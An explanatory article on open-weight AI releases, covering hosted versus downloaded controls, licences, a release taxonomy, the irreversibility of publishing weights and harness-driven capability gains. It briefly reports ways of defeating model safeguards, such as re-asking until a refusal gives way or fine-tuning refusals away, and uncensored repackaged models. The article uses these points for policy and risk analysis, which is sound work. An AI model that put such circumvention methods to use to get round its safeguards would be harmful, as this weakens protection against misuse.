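# Open-Weight AI Releases: Their Types, and the Case for Reviewing Frontier Releases Before Publication

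## What are model weights, and what changes when they are published?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chatbot website. Sharing weights is common. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) counts more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The dispute is about the most capable models. Developers can't take back weights that other people have already downloaded, so some researchers and officials want these models reviewed before release. Others think the harm to research, competition and independence would outweigh the benefits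 of a review.

### How a model runs from its weights

A language model's weights start as random numbers. The training software gives the model a passage of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software then measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Meta trained the larger versions of its first LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The result of training is a file of numbers, none of which means much on its own.

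To run the model, a computer splits a request into tokens, turns the tokens into lists of numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Running the model also requires a description of its architecture (which numbers multiply which) and a program to do the calculations. Developers who publish weights usually supply both. For example, the download page for a large Chinese model, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes a few lines of code for loading it.

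The harder part of running a large open-weight model is getting the hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, and rounding them to four bits still leaves about 1.4 terabytes. That is too much for a single consumer graphics card (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Ten Nvidia H200 processors, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would barely hold the four-bit version. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may use different ones.

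Small models need less hardware. Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, highlighted in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) the claim that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA could run on one graphics processor. By November 2026, he had a 27-billion-parameter model running on a laptop. People without the hardware for a large model can rent the hardware by the hour, or pay a company that has already loaded the weights.

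### Using a service and holding a copy

When someone uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the host's computers, which receive each request and return an answer. The host sees every request, can change the model at any time and can refuse a customer. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model offline and keep the same version for as long as it is useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) describes this as the difference between owning an AI and temporarily using one under a company's rules.

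Hosting a model also makes most protections against misuse possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The table lists the main controls.

| Control | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The host logs requests and looks for signs of abuse | Ends: a private machine reports nothing back |
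| Filters | Separate programs, called classifiers, check requests and answers and block some of them | Ends, unless whoever runs the copy chooses to add a filter |
| Account bans | The host cuts off a user, or admits only people it has vetted | Ends: there is no account to close |
| Repairs | The host fixes a weakness for every user at once | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one goes on working |
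| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | Ends: taking down the download page leaves existing copies in place |

A developer that publishes weights can keep all five controls on its own hosted version, but they are much less effective because users can go elsewhere. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already offered it from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A filter at one provider does not affect use through the other six, or by anyone who runs the model on their own servers.

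A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from doing harm. The controls in the table are service-level safeguards, which the host runs and which are not part of the weights. Developers can also train built-in safeguards into the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets those safeguards too. The usual example is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking exercise, and the testers got past the refusals without changing the weights, by asking again a few times.

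The main way to change a model after its release is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. It uses the procedure described above but starts from weights that already work, so it needs far less data and computing power than the original training. In 2019, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-2 model on Amazon reviews so that it would write a review to match a given star rating. The same procedure can teach a model a language, a company's house style, or to stop refusing requests. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service and can inspect the data that customers bring, but nobody inspects the data that people use to fine-tune their own copies.

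Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools such as a web browser or code interpreter, or fine-tuning. Test results depend on the testers' effort at elicitation as well as on the model. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort at this. Outsiders can elicit from a closed model only what the service allows, but once the weights are published, anyone can keep trying, including with methods developed after release.

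### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

News reports often call any downloadable model "open-source". In software the phrase has a settled meaning: people may use, study, modify and share a program, and they receive the source code that makes this practical. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, extended it to AI in late 2024. In the release-candidate text of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, a developer must supply three things:

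- the parameters, on terms that leave people free to use and change them;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

An open-weight release need only include the model's weights. With the weights alone, a person can run and fine-tune the model, but cannot retrace how the developer trained it or check the training data.

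The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI lets developers withhold training data that they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. This requirement is weaker than people tend to assume. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, describes the training data itself as a key element of the definition. Some critics wanted full access to all training data, but the Initiative replies, in the answers that accompany *THE open source ai definition 1.0*, that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

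Even so, few well-known models qualify. Volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder, which were made by research groups, and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. A licence alone can disqualify a model. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials, but *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes the release as open-source.

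The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to audit or rebuild a model, but much less for misuse. Every loss of control in the table follows from publishing the weights, whether or not the data and training code come with them. The Initiative treats safety rules as a separate conversation and leaves them out of its definition.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument over publishing weights began in earnest in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page of coherent prose. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and released only a smaller version with about 120 million parameters. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that other groups had the skill to reproduce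 the work.

In May 2019 OpenAI began calling its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and studying how people used each one before releasing the next. It released a version of GPT-2 with about 350 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, outside research groups studied the full model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size model.

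OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and shown that it could then produce propaganda for each. Releasing the models in stages gave OpenAI nine months of evidence before it published the largest one, but it could not have undone any release it had already made.

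Meta instead tried to limit who could get its model. On 24 February 2023 it offered LLaMA, in four sizes up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the whole package on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file that downloaders pass on to one another. *Runaway LLaMA* (2023) reports that users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023) reported that at least one GitHub copy went offline. A torrent, however, has no single host to which a company can send a notice. In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that Meta should have foreseen the model's spread, and asked what it had done to prevent it and to track how people used the model.

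Meta later published weights deliberately, for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024, and other companies did the same. The early open models were well behind closed models. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same composite.

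In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, under a licence that permits almost any use. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison over 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

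One commercial reason to publish a model's weights is that other companies can then serve customers the developer cannot. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. After Moonshot released the 1.56 terabytes of weights on 27 July, other companies could serve those customers.

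### Who publishes the strongest weights in late 2026

Moonshot held the lead at the start of December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored models on a common index built by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka then calculated each open-weight model's lag, which is how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

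| Model, as of 3 December 2026 | Weights | Score | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | 368 | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | Public since 4 November | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | Public since 1 December | 323 | 177 days |

The best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American downloadable model was about six months behind. On the day of its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro had trailed by only 64 days. The same method gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 at its launch, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which fits poorly with the finding that the gap was narrowest around R1. The size of the gap evidently depends on the tests used. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500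 sessions in which people gave models real work. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, open-weight models are further behind the strongest existing models than any of these figures suggest.

Many developers compete behind the leaders. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook rivals including Xiaomi and DeepSeek in October. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists releases from the first months of the year by the American start-up Arcee, by MiniMax, Alibaba and Ant Group in China, by Cohere in Canada and by Sarvam in India. The open-model newsletter Interconnects AI counts only four substantial sellers of closed models. Use is far more concentrated than supply, with about 200 models accounting for nearly half of all downloads from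 Hugging Face.

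## What kinds of open-weight release are there?

Gemma 3 270M, which Google released in August 2025, has 270 million weights and runs on a phone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about ten thousand times as many and needs a rack of specialised processors. Both are open-weight models, but they raise very different concerns. Three questions help to tell releases apart:

- What does the developer publish? It may be the weights alone, or also the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training.
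- Who may obtain the weights? The developer can let anyone download them or choose the recipients.
- How capable is the model, compared with the best open-weight model and the best closed model of the day?

Open-weight releases can be divided into four categories: small open models, research releases, limited-weight releases and frontier-weight releases. These names are not standard, and the categories can overlap, because "small" and "frontier" describe capability, "limited" describes who gets the weights, and "research" describes what the developer publishes and why.

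### Earlier ways of sorting releases

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and placed them on a scale with six levels:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists.
2. Staged: the developer widens access in steps and studies the risks in between.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a website or app.
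4. API: customers' own programs send requests to the model, and the developer may also sell fine-tuning.
5. Downloadable: people can download the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: people can download everything.

Outsiders can study and audit a system more easily when its release is more open, but the developer has less control over how people use it. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download.

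The scale has only two levels for systems with public weights, so Gemma 3 270M and Kimi K3 would be close together on it. It also doesn't rank systems by capability, though Solaiman charted language models by size. Those with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly near the open end, and the more powerful ones were mostly closed. That pattern no longer holds because developers now publish models with trillions of parameters.

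*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) classifies releases by what they contain. It lists 17 components and groups them into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
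| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research paper and the intermediate checkpoints |

White and colleagues distinguish completeness (how many components a developer publishes) from openness (whether the licences leave people free to use them). A release needs both to qualify for a class, so if the licence on any required component restricts use, the release drops to a lower class or out of the framework. Solaiman had listed BLOOM, a language model built by more than a thousand volunteer researchers, as fully open, but White and colleagues don't count it as open at all because its licence forbids certain uses. Kimi K3's licence also has conditions, so by the same rule K3 would not reach even Class III.

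The framework is useful to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but much less useful for judging danger, because a weak model with complete documentation ranks above a very capable one whose documentation is incomplete.

A person may also be free to download a model but unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes release from access, and divides access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to use a model. Technical usability is how much skill it takes to run or adapt the model. Utility is how well the model suits the task, including which languages it handles.

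Their cost estimates show how much resourcing can matter. In early 2025, the two strongest open-weight models on a Stanford University leaderboard were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. Running Llama at reduced precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000. Running it at full precision with the longest possible inputs took twelve, which cost about $300,000. DeepSeek V3 needed roughly $256,000 of processors. An eight-billion-parameter model from the same company ran on a personal computer.

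These costs are a real barrier for a student or a small laboratory, but they do less to prevent misuse, because people can use a hosted copy instead. Solaiman and colleagues also note that a simple chat window makes any model easier to use for people with little technical skill, including those who mean harm.

None of the three schemes sorts releases by how a model compares with its rivals, but some developers have started to do this themselves. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek now compares each planned release with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier closed models.

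### Small open models

A small open model is much weaker than the strongest models people can already download, and it usually runs on modest hardware. Anyone can download it, sometimes after accepting terms on a web page.

At four bits each, the weights of Gemma 3 270M take up about 135 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Google designed the model for fine-tuning on narrow jobs, such as sorting messages or pulling names out of documents. In Google's test on a Pixel 9 Pro phone, 25 conversations used 0.75% of the battery.

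A model with 27 billion parameters can still count as small. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of Chinese developers' licences, reports that Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, and attaches commercial conditions only to its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max. The small model attracts developers, and the conditions on the large one protect Alibaba's income from big customers.

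After publication, the developer of a small open model controls little except the next version. In its terms for Gemma 3, Google lists forbidden uses and reserves the right to restrict anyone who breaks the rules, but it can't remotely restrict a copy on an offline phone.

That is usually acceptable, because a weak model adds little to what people can already do. People misapply the category when they assume that a model with few weights must be weak. Better training can fit more ability into the same number of weights, so a developer has to test a small model to know whether it belongs in this category.

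### Research releases

In a research release, a developer publishes weights mainly so that other people can study them. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published Olmo 3 in November 2025. It has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both under the Apache 2.0 license. The institute also published the training data, the code and checkpoints from different stages of training. With these, a researcher can look for training documents that may have led to a particular answer, or find out when in training a skill appeared.

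Some research releases have a non-commercial licence, but developers also use such licences for other purposes. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, published its M2.7 model in 2026 under terms that barred commercial use, to protect its sales. BestHub explains that personal projects, coding on one's own machine, and academic or non-profit research remained free. It links the change in terms to cloud companies, which had been selling cheap access to other developers' open models.

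The developer of a research release decides which data and code to include, and can leave out anything that looks dangerous. But it can't limit the release to researchers, because anyone can use the files. The extra components can also add some risk. Solaiman warns that people can repurpose training code and other replication materials to build harmful systems. For example, someone with Olmo 3's full training recipe could add data that the institute excluded and retrain the model, though this would cost far more than fine-tuning the finished weights.

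A research release can also be a frontier-weight release if the model is strong enough, since calling it research does not change what the weights can do.

### Limited-weight releases

A limited-weight release gives the weights only to approved recipients or under conditions the developer can enforce. Some people would not call this open. It is an intermediate option for developers who want to give outsiders more than a hosted service can offer.

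The simplest method is an application form. Since November 2024, Google DeepMind has offered the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, to academics who apply and accept non-commercial terms. The developer chooses the recipients and has a contract with each, but it can't see what happens to the file once a recipient has it.

Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable because researchers share things with colleagues, and an approved user can lend a password or send the weights to somebody else. Solaiman still thinks gating is worthwhile because it makes the weights harder to get, but notes that it lets the developer decide who may do research.

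Hugging Face lets developers require users to fill out a form before downloading a model, and developers can approve requests by hand or automatically. A developer that approves everyone automatically gets a list of names but excludes nobody, so the release is public in practice.

Secured hardware gives the developer more control. In August 2025 Google made its closed Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that customers keep in their own data centres, sometimes without an internet connection. The weights are inside the customer's building, but the customer doesn't receive them as an ordinary file. Google protects both the model and the customer's information by using Nvidia processors with confidential computing, which encrypts data while the processor works on it. Banks and government agencies can use Gemini this way without sending their data to Google.

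This method can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that support confidential computing. It required physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. A customer that owns the building has physical access, so the developer still needs to trust the customer to some extent. At a disconnected site, the developer also can't monitor requests or repair the model remotely.

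Developers can also limit a release by time. In a staged release, a few partners might get the weights months before the public. The delay is useful only if the developer studies the model in the meantime and is willing to stop the public release.

### Frontier-weight releases

A frontier-weight release publishes the weights of a model that is as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best available, open or closed. Kimi K3 is the clearest case from 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* calls it "a true frontier model" and reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

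How near K3 came depends on the test. Hugging Face hosts Moonshot's description of the model, which includes these scores:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a command line) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

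K3 matched the closed models on command-line tasks but clearly trailed them in physics. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, falls into a gap between the four categories. It was much too capable to count as a small open model, but it was far behind the frontier on DeepSWE. Rules based on these categories would have to specify how close to the frontier a model must be to count as "near" it, and on which tests.

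Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer to the best closed models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, on a different scale from the one in Raschka's comparison. Three leading closed models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

The developer of a frontier model has most of its control over the model before publication, when it chooses the training data, the tests and the release date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights.

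Moonshot also offered both models as hosted services before releasing their weights. Scientific American reported a ten-day gap for K3, from 17 to 27 July. The gap for K3.1 Pro was twelve days, from 23 October to 4 November. During that time the company could watch how people used each model and could, in principle, have cancelled the release. But it had announced both weight-release dates in advance, and Solaiman estimates that serious study of a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. For comparison, OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full.

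Publishing the weights ends that choice. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as a flagship available for "independent deployment". If testers later found a dangerous ability that Moonshot had missed, the company could only warn people and publish a safer version.

### What a licence can control

A licence is the only form of control that remains once weights are published. Most conditions in recent licences concern money. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that allows almost any use, with one added condition. As Willison explains, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name.

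Moonshot AI's licence for K3 keeps that condition and also requires large hosting companies to reach a separate agreement. It exempts companies that use the model only internally, and anyone who uses it through Moonshot or a certified partner. In 虎嗅网's examples, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting models owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement as soon as it begins to host K3, even if K3 has earned it almost nothing.

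Other Chinese developers have made different choices. MiniMax replaced its ban on commercial use with a $20 million revenue threshold for its M3 model. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro but raised the peak-hour price of its own hosted service by 350%. The thresholds have brought in little money so far. 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of hosted models, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Moonshot has, however, used its licence to open talks with Microsoft and other companies about a revenue share of up to 30%.

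None of this does much for safety. K3's licence requires users to obey the law, which they must do anyway, but it doesn't list forbidden uses or prevent anyone from removing the model's refusals. Contracts for hosted versions can be stricter. Databricks, an American data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids customers from using them to train competing models. The K3 licence has no such rule, so a competitor can avoid the ban by downloading the weights.

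Enforcement is difficult even against a well-known company. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, says Cursor's revenue had reportedly passed $1 billion a year by November 2025. That is about $83 million a month, four times the level at which Moonshot's licence requires a product to display the name "Kimi K2.5". The blog describes Cursor's compliance as unresolved.

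The law is also uncertain. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, and that developers have been releasing them under licences meant for software, which may not cover them properly. A licence can influence a company with customers, assets and lawyers, but it will not stop an anonymous criminal.

### Six models compared

The table applies the three questions to real models.

| Model | Parameters | Licence | Who can get the weights | Category |
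|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M (Google, 2025) | 270 million | Google's own terms, with forbidden uses | Anyone who accepts the terms | Small open model |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba, 2026) | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Small open model |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Anyone, along with the data, code and checkpoints | Research release |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (2025) | Not public | Commercial contract | Customers, on secured hardware | Limited-weight release |
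| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | MIT | Anyone | Borderline frontier-weight release |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large companies | Anyone | Frontier-weight release |

Willison notes that DeepSeek V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model until K3 appeared. Even a leading open-weight model can be months behind the best closed ones, so V4-Pro's size doesn't determine its category.

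Licence terms do not correspond to the categories. DeepSeek's trillion-parameter model has fewer licence conditions than Google's very small one, so a regulator who judged risk by licence terms would rank these two models in the wrong order.

### Models that are hard to place

**A small model that is strong in one dangerous field.** A 27-billion-parameter model trained mainly on software vulnerabilities might do badly on general tests and still match the best closed models at breaking into computers. Its average score would make it a small open model, but for hacking it would be a frontier-weight release. It therefore makes sense to compare models separately in each dangerous field, as DeepSeek's policy does. A model can also be weaker in a dangerous field than it is overall. If cutting the hacking data worked as Moonshot intended, Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to the frontier in general than in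 hacking.

**A specialised biology model.** The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, published Evo 2 in February 2025. The model has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA rather than on text. The institute also published the training data and code, so Evo 2 is a research release. It can't hold a conversation or write software, and general AI tests don't measure its abilities. It should be compared with other biology models and existing laboratory methods, and by that standard it was at the frontier when it came out. Because the institute was concerned about misuse, it trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

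**A distilled model** is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger, stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to write about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned several smaller models on them. Solaiman and colleagues describe one of these, with eight billion parameters, as able to run on a personal computer. A distilled model belongs in the category that fits its own test results, which are usually below those of the original. But it may keep much of the original's skill in the field the examples covered, and it needs far less hardware. A frontier-weight release can therefore lead to many small models that the original developer never tested. Their legal position can also be confusing. For example, DeepSeek built the eight-billion-parameter model on Meta's Llama 3.1, so both companies' terms apply to it.

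**A limited release that leaks.** In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after its limited release in 2023. After a leak, the developer keeps its legal rights and respectable companies may avoid the stolen copy, but for everyone else the release is public. A developer planning a limited release of a dangerous model should therefore ask what would happen if everyone had it, and how likely that is with the protection it has chosen. A leak is much more likely when access is controlled by an application form than when the weights are kept on an encrypted processor.

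A frontier open-weight model can be ordinary a year later. SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama 2, from mid-2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. By early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 were the strongest open-weight models on the Stanford leaderboard, and by late 2026 several developers had published far better ones. The old weights can still do everything they could at release, including anything harmful, but they add less to what people can do now that stronger models can be downloaded. A label such as "frontier-weight" therefore needs a date. Kimi K3 qualified for it in July 2026 and will lose it as stronger weights are published.

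## Why does it matter that published weights cannot be recalled?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and so gave up the option of withdrawing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than three million a month.

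A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can still publish them later, but it can't recall weights once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. The paper was written for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which publishes the weights of its GLM models, so the point doesn't come only from critics of open release.

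### Why copies survive

A developer can't recall published weights mainly because it doesn't know where the copies are. Hugging Face counts downloads, but the count doesn't show who kept the file or passed it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can recall all existing copies, because people may have stored the weights on their own machines or uploaded them elsewhere.

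Withdrawing legal permission to use a model would not help much, because the developer would have to find the users first. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's licence forbade military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

Public mirrors are easier to find, though there may be many of them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight websites that share image generators and found 23,947 models whose makers advertised uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. The sites themselves had mirrored about 41% of these models elsewhere. One site, CivArchive, keeps records of models and links to files on other platforms. About 12% of the models in its part of the sample, or just under 1,000, were still available there after their original platform banned them. In April 2025 Civitai, a large site, tightened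 its rules, and the researchers saw a mass migration to CivArchive the next day.

That sample overstates how well an average model survives, because Wang and colleagues looked only for models that break the rules, which people have an unusual incentive to preserve. But people would have a similar incentive to preserve a frontier model withdrawn because it was dangerous.

Models derived from the original are a further problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the holder of a copy can do without the developer's knowledge: fine-tune it, combine it with other models, compress it for cheaper hardware, build it into a program that acts on its own, and pass on the result. Most derived models keep much of the original's ability, and many have new names and owners. Derived models are also popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, attributes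 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further general training and 4% to compressed models. About 7% of downloads go to models modified at least twice.

To recall a model, a developer would also have to trace its modified and repackaged versions, because removing the original leaves them in place. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 language models that people had modified after release and found that others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers.

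### What a developer can still do

A developer that regrets a release can stop offering the download, ask other sites to remove their copies, and publish a safer successor. Each step helps somewhat.

Stopping downloads of a model slows its spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out. This helps most in the first hours or days, before many people have the file. Microsoft tried something similar with a model that produces realistic speech. According to the project page for *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed its code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended. By then, copies had spread. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* is a converted copy of a seven-billion-parameter version, with instructions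 for running it. Microsoft's page doesn't list that version, though it still links to the weights of a smaller one.

Bengio and colleagues describe removal from the big platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who would otherwise find the model with a simple search. Removal does much less to stop a determined user. Platforms could still accomplish a lot by focusing on a few accounts, because 10a Labs found that three accounts were responsible for 52% of the compressed copies in its study. Other people could replace those accounts, but they would need time to rebuild the collection and its audience.

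A safer successor to a published model mostly helps people who want a safe model. If the old version has a security flaw, a business that uses it can switch to the new one, but Bengio and colleagues note that the developer can't make anybody update. Someone who values the old model for its dangerous ability has no reason to switch, unless the new one is so much better at everything else that the old one falls out of use. The UK AI Security Institute recommends successors partly to make the harmful model obsolete sooner.

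Once a model's weights are published, the remaining options are ways to limit the harm it can do. If a published model had to be reclassified as unacceptable, Tse and colleagues would turn to measures across the whole ecosystem. For a model that is good at hacking, software companies could hurry to fix the weaknesses it finds. For one that helps with biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more strictly. These measures are useful anyway, but they are slow and burden people who had no say in the release.

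### Abilities that appear after release

People can do more with a downloaded model over time, even though its weights stay the same. Part of this improvement comes from harnesses (also called scaffolds), software that calls a model many times, tracks its progress and gives it tools.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested how much harnesses written by stronger models could improve GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On its own, the model averaged 48.8% accuracy over four sets of test questions. With the best harness, it beat both the full-size GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b, running without harnesses, on all four. The gains were smaller where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed steps, and harnesses designed with human help still did better there. The experiment didn't measure dangerous skills, but it shows that an unchanged model can overtake much larger ones when better software becomes available.

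There is a mathematical reason to expect this. A model does a fixed number of calculations, layer by layer, each time it produces a token. Some problems, such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a network, need a longer chain of steps as they grow. A harness can have the model take one step, record where it got to and call the model again. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a harness can solve the hardest problems in a class called NL, which includes the route problem, even if each call to the model only looks something up. A single pass through the model can't solve them if a widely believed conjecture about the limits of fixed-depth computation is true. When the researchers trained a second model to imitate the harness's work, it did significantly worse than the harness.

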